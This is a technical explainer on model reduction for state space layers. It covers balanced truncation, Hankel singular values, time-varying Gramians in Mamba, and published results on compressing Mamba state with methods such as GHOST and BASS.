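In the balanced coordinates, A = [0.847, −0.136; −0.136, 0.553], and B and C both have the entries 1.296 and 0.566. Because A is no longer diagonal, the variables no longer have separate decay factors, but they are now ranked by how much of the input's effect on the output they carry.

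### Dropping the smallest values

Balanced truncation keeps the first r balanced variables and deletes the rows and columns of A, B and C that belong to the others. Setting r = 1 reduces the example to a single state with decay factor 0.847 and write and read weights of 1.296. An alternative is to drop mode 2 in the original coordinates.

| | Full system | One balanced variable | Mode 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
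| Response at lag 0 | 2 | 1.68 | 1 |
| Lag 1 | 1.4 | 1.42 | 0.9 |
| Lag 2 | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.81 |
| Lag 5 | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.590 |
| Lag 10 | 0.350 | 0.318 | 0.349 |
| Output under a constant input of 1 | 12 | 10.96 | 10 |

The factor 0.847, which matches neither mode, is a compromise that lets one variable approximate both the fast start and the slower decline. With random inputs, the variance of the error is 2.5% of the output variance for the balanced version and 13% for mode 1 alone.

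The method comes with a guarantee in terms of worst-case gain, the largest possible ratio between the size of a system's output sequence and the size of its input sequence. For the four-mode example this gain is 12, which a long constant input approaches. If y is the output of the full system and ŷ that of the reduced one, then for every input sequence u

size of (y − ŷ) ≤ 2 (σ_(r+1) + … + σ_N) × size of u

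The reduced system is also stable if the smallest value kept is strictly larger than the largest value dropped. *On the balanced truncation error bound and sign parameters from arrowhead realizations* (2020) traces the bound to Enns in 1984 and the stability result to Pernebo and Silverman in 1982.

For the example, the bound is 2 × 0.62 = 1.24. The true worst-case error is 1.04, the shortfall under a constant input. In continuous time, dropping a single σ value makes the bound exact. Dropping mode 2 gives an error of 2. *Balanced Realization* (Frazzoli, 2011) shows that any reduced model with k states has an error of at least σ_(k+1), measured from past inputs to future outputs. So no one-state system with D = 0 can have a worst-case error below 0.62, and no method could have done much better than balancing.

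The two ways of dropping variables differ more in the version with the two small weights. Deleting modes 3 and 4 directly gives an error of 0.083 under a constant input. Balanced truncation to two variables gives an error of at most 0.003, because the two variables it keeps also capture nearly all of the effect of modes 3 and 4.

A reduced model can have a small worst-case error and still lose most of the response at long lags. At lag 40, the full example still returns 0.0148 of an input, while the one-variable version returns 0.0022, about a seventh as much. Both numbers are tiny next to a gain of 12, so the error bound hardly reflects the loss, but it might matter to a network that relies on a faint trace of an input far back in the sequence.

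### When the values fall quickly

Some systems can lose most of their state with almost no effect on the output. Suppose, for example, that the Mamba channel used earlier, with 16 real decay factors from 0.90 to 0.20, has every entry of B and C fixed at 1. P and Q are then equal, so the bound on the eigenvalues of P also applies to the Hankel singular values. Keeping five balanced variables and dropping the other eleven gives a worst-case error below 0.006% of the channel's peak gain.

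The chain of 20 nodes that passes on all its content is the opposite extreme. If the output reads the last node, the chain returns each input unchanged 19 steps later. P and Q are both the identity matrix, so all 20 Hankel singular values equal 1. The chain has no spare variables, since it must hold 20 separate numbers to produce this delay. The bound is useless here too, because it is at least 2 for any truncation, whereas deleting the whole system would cause an error of only 1, the chain's peak gain.

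Whether a trained layer is closer to the Mamba channel or to the chain depends on the training method and has to be measured.

### Trained layers do not empty their states unprompted

Ezoe and Sato, in *Model Compression Method for S4 with Diagonal State Space Layers*, cut each system in a trained movie-review classifier from 128 modes to 8. Accuracy fell from 82% to chance, but retraining from the reduced matrices raised it to 84%. Forgione, Mejari and Piga (2024), in *Model order reduction of deep structured state-space models*, added a penalty on the Hankel singular values while training a network on aircraft vibration data. They could then truncate 89 of the 100 states in each layer with a loss of under 1% in fit, compared with 28 states after ordinary training.

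Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025), in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, applied the penalty to standard long-sequence benchmarks. Their layers follow S5, a successor of S4 in which all the channels of a layer share one state. For images, 512 channels share a state with 384 entries. The penalty added to the ordinary training loss is a small constant times the sum of all the Hankel singular values in all layers. Individual values can have kinks where two of them cross, but they prove that the sum is smooth, so gradient descent can work with it. They also build A from two-by-two rotation blocks, which makes computing the Gramians fast enough to repeat at every training step. The penalty lengthened training by 59% on the image task, 12% on digits and 15% on reviews.

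After training, each layer is balanced and truncated. Every layer keeps the same share of its own sum of values, so some layers lose more states than others. The table gives test accuracy in percent after removing 60% or 80% of the states without retraining.

| Task | Chance | 60% removed, with penalty | 60% removed, without | 80% removed, with penalty | 80% removed, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
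| Greyscale images | 10 | 81.8 | 71.3 | 81.4 | 21.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 99.5 | 91.3 | 98.9 | 11.1 |
| Movie reviews | 50 | 87.3 | 71.5 | 87.0 | 51.3 |
| Pathfinder | 50 | 65.9 | 60.2 | 50.5 | 50.4 |
| Path-X | 50 | 87.7 | 56.1 | 54.0 | 50.2 |

Without the penalty, training spread the effect of input on output over most of the state, and the Hankel singular values fell slowly. With the penalty, three of the five tasks needed only about a fifth of the state. On Pathfinder, where the model must decide whether a drawn path connects two points, the penalty barely changed the distribution of the values, and truncation hurt performance nearly as much as before. Compression therefore worked when the values fell quickly but not otherwise, as the theory predicts.

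Results at 90% removal are less reliable. For the image task, Schwerdtner and colleagues report 51% in their main comparison but a median of 28% over three training runs. A cruder penalty on the diagonal blocks of A reached 56% at 90% removal, but did clearly worse at 80% removal.

None of this helps with a model already trained without the penalty. A linear change of coordinates doesn't alter the layer's Hankel singular values, so it can't increase the share of the state that contributes little to the effect of input on output.

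### Shrinking the state during training

Chahine and colleagues remove states while the network is still learning. They start a Linear Recurrent Unit at full size and, on most tasks, pause four times during the first tenth of training. At each pause they compute the Hankel singular values of every layer and find the smallest r whose values make up a chosen share of the total, such as 90%. If that would remove more than 5% of the states, they balance and truncate the layer, diagonalise it again and resume training. (By this rule the four-mode example would shrink to one variable at a 90% share, since 5.98 is 90.6% of the total, but would keep two at 95%.)

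On CIFAR-10 images, the rule with a 90% share reduced the state from 384 to about 93 entries. The network reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for the full-sized one, and trained 1.5 times as fast. A network that had 93 entries from the start reached only 81.8%. On handwritten digits, shrinking from 256 entries to 13 gave 95.9%, compared with 92.6% for a network that started at 13. The extra entries evidently helped early in training, even though the finished network could do without them.

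On three other tasks, the procedure brought no such gain. Networks that started small did about as well as the shrunken ones, and on one task about as well as the full-sized network, so the procedure had little room to improve performance.

In a control experiment, Chahine and colleagues tested whether the ranking matters by cutting digit classifiers from 256 states to 32 in four stages, with ten random seeds per condition. Removing the states with the smallest values caused almost no drop in accuracy. Removing states at random caused visible drops, from which the networks partly recovered. Removing the states with the largest values caused severe damage that the remaining 90% of training could not repair. This is good evidence that the values track something the network uses, at least in a one-layer model on an easy task.

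The method also works only if directions that look negligible early in training stay negligible. Theory guarantees only that a small weight update changes each Hankel singular value slightly, so thousands of updates could still reorder them. In the runs that Chahine and colleagues tracked, the order settled within the first few thousand steps and then mostly held.

These experiments are consistent with the slow decay that Schwerdtner and colleagues found after ordinary training. Chahine and colleagues removed states early and then trained for a long time, so the remaining states could adapt to replace the missing ones. Their result shows that a network can learn to work with a quarter of the state, but not that three quarters of the state are idle in a layer after ordinary training. The accuracies without the penalty suggest that those states are often in use.

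### Equal energy does not mean equally likely

Hankel singular values weight all input sequences of the same energy equally. In real text or images, a layer receives some sequences more often than others, and this can change the ranking. If the inputs to the four-mode example alternate between 1 and −1, mode 1 settles into swings of 0.53 and mode 2 into swings of 0.67. Mode 2 then contributes more than half of the output, compared with a sixth under a constant input. The one-variable balanced version misses 24% of this output, compared with 9% under a constant input. A layer whose inputs mostly alternate would need a ranking based on those inputs.

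A large value also does not determine what its direction means. In the example, the first balanced variable is fully described as a weighted sum of past inputs, with weights 0.93 × 0.9^j + 0.36 × 0.5^j. In a network, earlier layers compute u, and A, B and C do not show whether u tracks a brushstroke, a negation or nothing we can name. The directions may not even be well defined. In the delay chain, all the values are equal, so every rotation of the 20 variables is as balanced as the original. When two values are close but not equal, a small change in the model's weights can rotate their directions substantially.

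### From one layer to the whole network

The error bound covers a single linear system from u to y. The nonlinear functions, gates and normalisations that follow can each shrink or enlarge an error. For example, a normalisation that divides a weak signal by its size enlarges any error in that signal by the same factor. The next layer then receives altered inputs, and its own truncation adds further error. One could multiply the bound by the worst amplification of every later block, but over many layers the product would usually be too large to be useful.

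The Hankel singular values also depend on the scale of the inputs and outputs, but not of the state. Doubling C and halving the linear map directly after it leaves the network's function unchanged but doubles every Hankel singular value of that layer. Comparing shares within a layer, as both papers do, removes such a common factor but does not correct for individual channels. Q adds up the energy of all 512 output channels with equal weight, even if half of them have no effect on the rest of the network.

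For these reasons the teams judge their reduced networks by test accuracy, which is a coarse measure. A digit classifier that keeps 99% accuracy after losing 80% of its states may still have very different internal signals. The bound does not apply to Mamba and Mamba-2, because it assumes that A, B and C stay the same at every step.

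## What changes when each token sets the matrices, as in Mamba?

In a time-invariant layer, how an output responds to an earlier input depends only on the number of steps between them. This makes text harder to model, because related words can be any distance apart. Gu and Dao tested this limitation with a copying task in which the tokens to remember appear at random positions among filler. A network with S4 layers reached 18.3% accuracy. When they let each token set B, C and the step size, accuracy rose to 97.0%.

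The change also removes the assumption behind the rank tests, Gramians and error bounds described so far.

### The two roles of a token

Let x_k be the vector of all the channel inputs at token k, after the short convolution, and let u_k be its entry for one channel. That channel of a Mamba-1 layer computes

h_k = A_k h_(k-1) + B_k u_k

y_k = C_k h_k + D u_k

where

A_k = diag(exp(Δ_k r_1), …, exp(Δ_k r_N))

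B_k = Δ_k S_B x_k

C_k = (S_C x_k)ᵀ

Δ_k = ln(1 + exp(w x_k + β))

Training sets the negative rates r_i, the matrices S_B and S_C, the row w and the number β, which stay the same for every text. Each token supplies the signal u_k that the layer writes into the state. It also determines where the signal goes (B_k), what the layer reads out (C_k) and how much of the old state remains (through the step size Δ_k). Gu and Dao saw no need to make the rates depend on the token, because the rates act only through their product with Δ_k.

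The step size works like a gate. For a single mode with rate −1 and a fixed write weight of 1, exact discretisation gives

h_k = (1 − g_k) h_(k-1) + g_k u_k

where g_k lies between 0 and 1 and rises with w x_k + β. A token with g_k near 0 leaves the state almost unchanged, and one with g_k near 1 replaces it.

Mamba-2 uses the same two equations, but A_k is the identity matrix times a single number a_k between 0 and 1. According to Shang and colleagues, B_k and C_k come from a linear map followed by a short convolution and a SiLU, a smooth nonlinear function, and B_k also includes the step size.

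Because the token is both signal and setting, the map from tokens to outputs is nonlinear even though each line looks linear. Vo, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying the Token Dynamics of Deep Selective State Space Models*, eliminate the state to make this visible. If all the modes of a channel share a rate r, token s contributes

(x_tᵀ S_Cᵀ S_B x_s) Δ_s exp(r (Δ_(s+1) + … + Δ_t)) u_s

to output t. With the step sizes held constant, doubling x_s quadruples this contribution, since x_s appears once in the bracket and again as u_s. Doubling x_t as well multiplies it by eight.

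### Fixing the matrices along one text

The usual approach is to run the model on a text, record A_k, B_k and C_k at every token, and treat them as given. This gives a linear time-varying system with input u. *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (Bhattacharya, 2026) calls a Mamba layer "linear time-varying along each realized trajectory".

Starting from an empty state, the recurrence gives

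h_0 = B_0 u_0

h_1 = A_1 B_0 u_0 + B_1 u_1

h_2 = A_2 A_1 B_0 u_0 + A_2 B_1 u_1 + B_2 u_2

Each earlier input passes through every A that comes after it. Write Φ(t,s) for the product A_t A_(t-1) … A_(s+1), with Φ(s,s) equal to the identity matrix. The response of output t to the input at token s is then

G(t,s) = C_t Φ(t,s) B_s

plus D when t = s. If the matrices never change, this reduces to the familiar C A^(t-s) B. In Mamba-1 the product has a simple form, because exponentials multiply by adding their exponents:

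G(t,s) = Σ_i C_(t,i) B_(s,i) exp(r_i (Δ_(s+1) + … + Δ_t))

The sum of the step sizes replaces the lag, so the state may decay less over ten tokens with small steps than over one token with a large step. In Mamba-2, the response of output t to token s is the product a_t … a_(s+1) times the dot product of C_t and B_s, so token s can affect output t within a channel only if C_t and B_s are not orthogonal.

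Dao and Gu arrange these responses in a triangular matrix and prove that every block on or below its diagonal has rank at most N. The rank is bounded because inputs up to step k can affect later outputs only through the N numbers in h_k. The block that links those inputs to those outputs is the time-varying counterpart of the Hankel matrix, and it now differs at each step.

The same numbers look like attention weights, since they measure how much output t depends on token s. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) uses them to draw attention maps for Mamba. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extends the matrix to cover the convolution, the gate and the normalisation. Token scores such as the one by Mabrok and Zafari also build on this response.

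### What the fixed matrices leave out

The fixed matrices reproduce the layer's outputs on the recorded text exactly, but they do not correctly predict the effect of changing a token, because the new token also changes the layer's actual matrices.

A small example shows the size of the error. Take one mode with a constant decay factor of 0.9, and let the write weight and the read weight both equal the input:

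h_k = 0.9 h_(k-1) + u_k²

y_k = u_k h_k

For the inputs 1 and 2, the state is 1 and then 4.9, so the second output is 9.8. With the matrices held fixed, that output's response is 2 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 to the first input and 2 × 2 = 4 to the second. Weighted by the inputs, these responses sum to the output, 1.8 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 9.8. The table compares the predictions of the fixed-matrix responses with those of the full derivative when one input changes.

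| Change | Fixed matrices | Full derivative | Actual change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input from 1 to 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.378 |
| Second input from 2 to 2.1 | 0.40 | 1.29 | 1.351 |
| First input from 1 to −1 | −3.6 | −7.2 | 0 |

In a layer, a small change in x_s changes a later output y_t by

C_t Φ(t,s) [B_s du_s + (dB_s) u_s + (dA_s) h_(s-1)]

where d marks the resulting small change in each quantity. The fixed-matrix analysis keeps only the first term in the bracket. It omits the change in where the token writes and the change in how much earlier content the token erases. At t = s there is one more omitted term, (dC_s) h_s, for the change in what the token reads.

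The erasing term can matter even when a token writes nothing. Suppose u_s is zero in one channel, but the rest of x_s sets a step size of 3. A mode with rate −1 then keeps only 5% of its content. The token adds nothing of its own to this channel's later outputs, but replacing it with a token that sets a step size of 0.105 would leave 18 times as much earlier content in that mode.

The full derivative is itself only a local approximation, as the last row of the table shows, and swapping one word for another is not a small change. For a swap within one layer there is an exact formula. Mark the new values with a prime and replace the bracket by

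(A_s′ − A_s) h_(s-1) + B_s′ u_s′ − B_s u_s

This holds if x changes only at position s. In a real model, the convolution also carries a new token into the next three positions. In deeper layers, the new token can alter every later x, and therefore every later matrix.

**If a researcher adds a vector v to a layer's state after token s and leaves the text unchanged, the layer's output at token t changes by exactly C_t Φ(t,s) v.** This is because the layer's matrices depend on its inputs, which come from the layers below, and not on its state. The time-varying theory therefore describes exactly how a state affects the layer's outputs. For inputs, it describes a hypothetical experiment in which someone changes the signal u but keeps the matrices fixed.

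### Why Mamba-2 needs many tokens to fill its state

With a constant B, a single channel of a Mamba-2 head could reach only one line in its 128-dimensional state. Token-dependent write vectors change this. Since a_k is just a number, the state is

h_t = Σ_s (a_t a_(t-1) … a_(s+1)) u_s B_s

with the sum running over the tokens up to t. This is a weighted sum of the write vectors so far. None of the decay factors is zero, so if the signals may take any values, the reachable states are exactly the span of B_0, …, B_t.

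Each token adds at most one dimension to the span, so making all 128 directions reachable requires 128 tokens whose write vectors are linearly independent. Even a long text may not have them. In the first layer, a text that repeats one token produces the same write vector at every position once the convolution's four-token window is full, so its write vectors span at most four dimensions, however long it is.

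All the channels of a head share these write vectors, but each channel has its own signals. If all the signals could be chosen freely, the same 128 tokens could bring every channel to any chosen state. The signals can't be chosen freely, because each token determines its write vector and all of its signals together.

In Mamba-1, the input u is also limited in range because it comes out of a SiLU, which never falls below about −0.28. The earlier example needed inputs of 2.5 and −1.25 to reach the state (1, 0) in two steps, and a Mamba-1 layer cannot produce −1.25. To remove content from a mode, the layer has to use a write weight of the opposite sign or a large step size.

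Dually, in Mamba-2 the outputs from step k onward depend on h_k only through its part in the span of the read vectors C_k, C_(k+1) and so on. Whether a direction is observable therefore depends on text that the model may not have processed yet, and can differ from one continuation to another.

### Gramians that change at every step

Along a fixed text, each step has its own pair of Gramians:

P_k = A_k P_(k-1) A_kᵀ + B_k B_kᵀ

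Q_k = A_(k+1)ᵀ Q_(k+1) A_(k+1) + C_kᵀ C_k

P_k starts from zero before the first token and accumulates forwards. Computing Q_k requires the rest of the text, because it accumulates backwards from zero after the last token.

The Gramians P_k and Q_k keep their meaning. With the matrices fixed, the least input energy that produces the state h at step k is hᵀ P_k⁻¹ h, and a state h at step k produces an output energy of hᵀ Q_k h if no further signal arrives. Suppose a Mamba-2 state has two entries, the decay factor is 0.9 and the first write vector is (1, 0). If the second is (0, 1), reaching the state (0, 1) takes an energy of 1. If the second is (1, 0.01), the two write vectors are still independent, but reaching the same state takes an energy of about 22,000. So counting independent write vectors, like the rank test, doesn't show how much energy it takes to reach a state.

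The eigenvalues of P_k Q_k are the same in all coordinates, and their square roots are the Hankel singular values at step k. Shokoohi, Silverman and Van Dooren (1983), in *Linear Time-Variable Systems*, defined balanced coordinates for time-varying systems, where the coordinates have to change from step to step.

Sandberg and Rantzer (2004) proved in *Balanced truncation of linear time-varying systems* that truncation in balanced coordinates still has upper and lower error bounds, which generalise the time-invariant formulas. They also proved that the truncated system is stable from input to output, and their method lets the number of retained variables vary over time.

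Kalman's limit of N steps no longer holds, because it relies on the Cayley-Hamilton theorem, which concerns powers of a single matrix. In a time-varying system, a direction that was unreachable for the first thousand tokens may become reachable at the next one.

The surviving bound is also limited to one text at a time. It compares the full and reduced systems for any signal u sent through that text's matrices. Another text has different matrices, different balanced coordinates and a different bound. This is compatible with Shang and colleagues' statement that the time-invariant guarantee does not hold for selective SSMs. They apply one fixed change of coordinates to all texts, which Sandberg and Rantzer's result does not cover, and they judge it by testing the compressed model.

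Bhattacharya also objects that methods that delete individual modes from Mamba-1 do not balance the system first, so even a valid bound for balanced truncation would not apply to them. Balancing a Mamba-1 channel would generally mix modes with different decay factors, so A_k would no longer be diagonal.

A guarantee for every text at once would need a different theory. *Model reduction of nonstationary LPV systems* (2007) treats systems whose matrices depend on a parameter that varies over time. A bound that held for every possible parameter sequence would also hold for Mamba, even though the tokens set both the parameters and the signals. But the bound could be very loose, because it would have to cover sequences that no text produces.

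### Building the properties in

Some researchers have tried to make controllability or observability part of the design. Hamdan, Pan and Cetin (2024), in *Sparse Mamba*, did so with canonical forms, which are standard layouts for the matrices. In the controllable form, A has ones just above the diagonal, free numbers in its last row and zeros elsewhere, and B is (0, …, 0, 1). Modes 1 and 2 of the four-mode example become

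A = [0, 1; −0.45, 1.4], B = (0, 1), C = (−1.4, 2)

The response is still 2, 1.4, 1.06 and so on. Each multiplication by A moves the newest input one entry up, so the columns B, AB, A²B and so on are independent whatever the last row of A contains. The observable form is the transpose.

Hamdan and colleagues trained small models of about 64 million parameters and compared their perplexity.

| Training data | Mamba | Controllable form | Observable form |
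|---|---|---|---|
| Code (CodeParrot) | 10.46 | 9.89 | 10.05 |
| Web text (OpenWebText) | 99.25 | 98.54 | 99.37 |
| Scientific papers | 70.33 | 69.62 | 72.27 |
| Cosmopedia | 30.50 | 30.02 | 30.12 |

The headline improvement of 5% is for code. On the other three datasets, the controllable form improved by 0.7% to 1.6%. The observable form did worse than Mamba on two of the four datasets. The controllable form also removed about 131,000 parameters, or 0.2% of the total.

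These differences are weak evidence for the value of controllability. With fixed matrices, a change of coordinates brings any controllable single-input system into the controllable form, so the form excludes only uncontrollable systems, which training almost never produces. The form also doesn't strengthen weakly driven directions, because a change of coordinates leaves the Hankel singular values unchanged. But it does change which numbers training adjusts, and this can affect the result whether or not controllability matters.

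Hamdan and colleagues also replace any non-negative rate in Mamba-2 with −0.00001 to keep the state from growing. Shang and colleagues describe Mamba-2's decay factor as always between 0 and 1, which would make this correction unnecessary.

*Observability conditions for neural state-space models* (Gracyk, 2025) instead adds penalties to the training loss. One is positive whenever the determinant of OᵀO, where O is the observability matrix, falls below a chosen constant. Another, meant for Mamba, takes less compute. It penalizes eigenvalues of A that differ by less than a set margin and read weights that are too close to zero in coordinates where A is diagonal. This adds a margin to Gilbert's rule for diagonal systems.

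The margin does little to ensure that every direction shows strongly in the output. With every read weight fixed at 1, the newly initialised Mamba channel from earlier meets both conditions of the easier-to-compute penalty with a margin of 1, yet at most five of its 16 directions show in the output at comparable strength. In Mamba-2, training cannot satisfy the condition on the eigenvalues, because all the modes of a head have the same rate.

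Equal rates also explain a puzzling example in Gracyk's paper, where A is the identity matrix and C has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The system is unobservable, and Gracyk concludes that checking whether C maps an eigenvector to zero is not a sufficient test. The test is sufficient if it covers all the eigenvectors, as it must when decay factors coincide. Every non-zero vector is an eigenvector of the identity matrix. C maps none of the three coordinate axes to zero, but it does map (1, 1, −1) to zero.

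Both proposals establish their guarantees for fixed matrices, and the guarantees may fail when the matrices change. Suppose two modes have decay factors 0.9 and 0.5, and the write vector at step k is (0.9^k, 0.5^k). The current A and B pass the rank test at every step. But by step k, every earlier contribution has decayed into a multiple of that step's write vector, so the inputs can only reach states on one line. The reverse can happen in Mamba-2, where the matrices at each step fail the test but a varied text can make the whole state reachable.

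One guarantee carries over to Mamba-1 if only the step size depends on the token, the rates are all different, and the write weights, apart from the factor Δ_k, are constant and non-zero. Any N tokens then make all N modes reachable, whatever their step sizes. Otherwise, some weighted sum of N exponentials with different real rates would be zero at N different times, but such a sum has at most N − 1 zeros. The proof fails if the write vector also depends on the token. Even when the proof holds, the inputs needed to reach a state can be as enormous as those in the time-invariant case.

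## Which parts of the state do trained Mamba models write and read?

The Gramians P_k and Q_k of a selective SSM depend on the text and the step. To learn which state directions a trained model uses in general, researchers run it on sample text and average the results to get empirical Gramians. Most of this work aims at compression. Researchers delete the directions that seem unimportant and measure how much worse the model then predicts text, which also tests whether those directions matter.

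### Estimating Gramians from data

Engineers developed empirical Gramians for nonlinear systems, where the Lyapunov equations do not apply. *emgr* (Himpe, 2016) describes the usual method, which estimates P by sending a brief pulse into each input of a simulated system and adding up h hᵀ along the state's path. To estimate Q, one displaces each state variable in turn and records the outputs. In a stable linear system, a pulse brings the state to A^j B after j steps, so these estimates equal P and Q exactly. In a nonlinear system, they depend on the size of the pulses, so one averages over several sizes.

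The Mamba studies use ordinary text instead of pulses, which do not suit a language model because every token acts on all the channels at once and also sets the matrices. Their Gramians therefore describe how the sample text affects the state, so a direction that the sample never drives looks unreachable even if other text would drive it strongly.

*GHOST* (Menezes and Kyrillidis, 2026) presents a method of the same name that scores each of the 128 state coordinates of Mamba-2 separately. The score for coordinate i is the square root of the average of h_i² C_i² over tokens and channels, where h_i is the coordinate's content in a channel and C_i is its read weight at the same token. The factor h_i² stands in for controllability, and C_i² stands in for observability. C_i² ignores later outputs, but this loses little because the average counts the same content again whenever a later token reads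 it.

On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, deleting the half of the coordinates with the lowest scores raised perplexity from 13.17 to 14.23. Ranking by h_i² alone gave 14.56 and ranking by C_i² alone gave 16.16, so most of the benefit comes from measuring how much content a coordinate holds. Deleting the coordinates with the smallest trained weights gave 29.34, worse than the 17.77 from deleting coordinates at random.

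Shang and colleagues keep the relations between coordinates as well. Their method, BASS (balanced state subspaces), collects the write and read vectors of each layer over 4,096 tokens and forms two full 128-by-128 matrices:

W_c = average of B_t B_tᵀ

W_o = average of C_t C_tᵀ

W_c could replace P if the decay factor were constant and the signals u_t had mean zero and were unrelated to each other and to the write vectors. The average of h hᵀ would then be a constant times W_c. Real signals do not have mean zero, and the measurements below show that this has a large effect on the state.

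BASS then finds the balanced directions of W_c and W_o and keeps the leading r. For example, in a two-coordinate state where every write and read vector is a multiple of (1, 1), both coordinates always hold the same number and get the same GHOST score. Deleting either coordinate halves the output, but keeping only the direction (1, 1) preserves all of it.

The state can be rotated in this way because all the modes of a Mamba-2 head share one decay factor. However, Nazari and Rusch (2026) point out in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* that the rotation cannot be built into the weights before the short convolution, because the convolution filters each coordinate of the write and read vectors separately. They therefore only select which coordinates to keep, and find that they can often remove half of them from models related to Mamba-2 with a modest rise in perplexity. BASS instead applies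 the rotation after the convolution, at every token, which adds less than 1% to the time for processing a prompt.

Unlike classical balanced truncation, BASS projects the write and read vectors orthogonally onto the chosen directions. The classical projection is generally oblique, because the axes of the balanced coordinates need not be perpendicular in the original ones. The error bound for balanced truncation would therefore not cover BASS even if the matrices were fixed.

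### One strong direction and many weak ones

For each head, Shang and colleagues computed an effective rank from the singular values s_i of the state:

(Σ s_i²)² / Σ s_i⁴

The effective rank equals 1 if one direction holds all the energy, and n if n directions hold equal shares. The median head had an effective rank of 1.16 in the smallest model (130 million parameters) and 1.33 in the largest (2.7 billion), out of a possible 64 or more. In the median head, one direction held 87% to 93% of the energy.

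That direction nearly coincides with the layer's average write vector, with a median cosine between 0.88 and 0.95. The individual write vectors vary much more, and two successive ones have a cosine of only about 0.5.

Varied writes can produce a nearly one-dimensional state because their average accumulates faster than their fluctuations. Each token's write, u_s B_s, is the sum of an average and a fluctuation around it. With a constant decay factor a, the averages add up, so their energy grows by a factor of 1/(1 − a)². Unrelated fluctuations partly cancel, so their energy grows by only 1/(1 − a²). For a = 0.99, the two factors are 10,000 and about 50. Even if the average has only a tenth of the fluctuations' energy in each write, it ends up with about 20 times their energy in the state. The strong direction is in effect a running mean of the text so far.

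In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) found something similar in the 130-million-parameter Mamba-1. They reduced the final state to one number per channel by averaging its 16 modes, and compared the resulting vectors across sentences. Sentences about cats and about quantum entanglement gave vectors that differed only in the third or fourth decimal place. A classifier trained on these vectors to recognise grammatical sentences gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences.

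Another of Wagh and Singh's results contradicts their description of this as a complete collapse. A classifier trained on the same kind of vector reached 79.0% accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews, compared with 84.4% for one trained on the average of the layer's outputs. The state evidently holds information about the sentence, in small deviations from a large constant part.

The output depends heavily on such small deviations. According to Shang and colleagues, the output's energy is spread over about ten times as many directions as the state's. These directions also don't line up with the coordinates. In the five models, the eight leading balanced directions held 86% to 90% of the empirical Hankel energy (the sum of the squared Hankel singular values computed from W_c and W_o), while the best eight coordinates by any of three rankings held 29% to 43%. Balanced directions maximise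 this share by construction, so only tests of the compressed models can show whether the difference matters.

### What it costs to delete directions

Shang and colleagues compressed five Mamba-2 models and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. They also hid a five-digit number in a 512-token text and tested whether each model could reproduce it. The table gives averages over the five models, with recall of the number as a share of the uncompressed models' recall.

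| | Half the state: rise in perplexity | Half: recall kept | A quarter: rise in perplexity | A quarter: recall kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | 1.6 | 67% | 111 | 1% |
| BASS, equal budgets | 0.8 | 69% | 3.0 | 5% |
| BASS, spectral budgets | 0.3 | 97% | 1.3 | 77% |

The figure of 111 comes mostly from two models on which GHOST failed badly. On the largest model, perplexity rose by 3.6. The comparison at half the state is more representative, and when Shang and colleagues ran GHOST on the smallest model, perplexity rose by nearly the same amount as Menezes and Kyrillidis had reported.

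Equal budgets keep the same number of directions in every layer, while spectral budgets divide the same total unequally among the layers. The spectral allocation starts each layer at a small minimum, then repeatedly adds one direction to the layer where it preserves the most Hankel energy. At half the state, switching from equal to spectral budgets improved recall far more than switching from coordinates to balanced directions.

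Spectral budgets do not preserve every ability. With half the state, the score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell 8.8 percentage points, about the same as with equal budgets. It fell only 5.1 points with a variant that protects the layers most important for LAMBADA. But with a quarter of the state, that variant kept only 56% of the five-digit recall, compared with 77% for the original spectral budgets. The two tasks depend on different layers, so a budget tuned for one can hurt the other.

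### Why a few layers carry recall

To find where recall happens, Shang and colleagues reduced one layer at a time to eight directions. The 24-layer model normally recovers the number in 76% of cases. Reducing layer 4 lowered this by 67 percentage points, layer 14 by 45 and layer 10 by 34. No other layer lowered it by more than 5. In each of the larger models, three layers also accounted for most of the effect.

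The reason is that what Mamba-2 retrieves depends on the dot product of C_t and the write vector B_s. To return one digit without the others, C_t has to align with that digit's write vector and be nearly orthogonal to the rest, so the write vectors must spread across many directions of comparable strength. If almost all of them point the same way, every read returns roughly the same blend of recent tokens, which may help to predict the topic but not a particular digit.

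The layers that carry recall have such spectra. In the three most sensitive layers of each model, the directions beyond the 32nd make up 10% to 40% of the Hankel spectrum, compared with 3% to 5% in the median layer. An equal budget of 32 directions per layer deletes these directions. In the smallest model, the spectral budget gave the three layers 98, 80 and 69 directions without using any recall data.

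Shang and colleagues then shuffled the same budgets among the layers. Recall in the smallest model fell from 43% to zero, so it matters which layers keep many directions, not only that some do. Perplexity barely reflects such differences in recall. Two other budgets for this model gave perplexities of 29.20 and 28.67, but recall of 8% and 52%.

*State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to suggest the opposite for a different model. It reports that in Qwen3-Next the low-rank heads are indispensable and many high-rank heads are redundant. But it measures rank differently, by counting every singular value larger than a ten-thousandth of the largest. Suppose a Mamba-2 head has 93% of its energy in one direction and the rest spread evenly over 63 others. It would have full rank by that count, but an effective rank of 1.16 by Shang and colleagues' formula.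 Qwen3-Next also includes attention layers, so it does not rely on the state alone.

### An exact account for each mode

GHOST's score for a single coordinate correctly measures the output that disappears when one deletes it, but the scores for several coordinates do not simply add up. Bhattacharya solves this problem for Mamba-1. Because its modes do not mix, the part of a channel's output that comes from the state is an exact sum of contributions

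m_i = gate × C_i × h_i

from each mode i at each token. If one deletes a set of modes, the squared error over a stretch of text is the sum of all entries G_ij for modes i and j in the set, where G_ij is the sum of m_i m_j over the tokens.

Suppose mode 1 contributes 3 and mode 2 contributes −2 at a certain token. Deleting mode 1 gives a squared error of 9, and deleting mode 2 gives 4. Deleting both gives only 1, because their contributions mostly cancel. This cancellation appears in the off-diagonal entries of G, which are −6, but is missing from a ranking of single modes.

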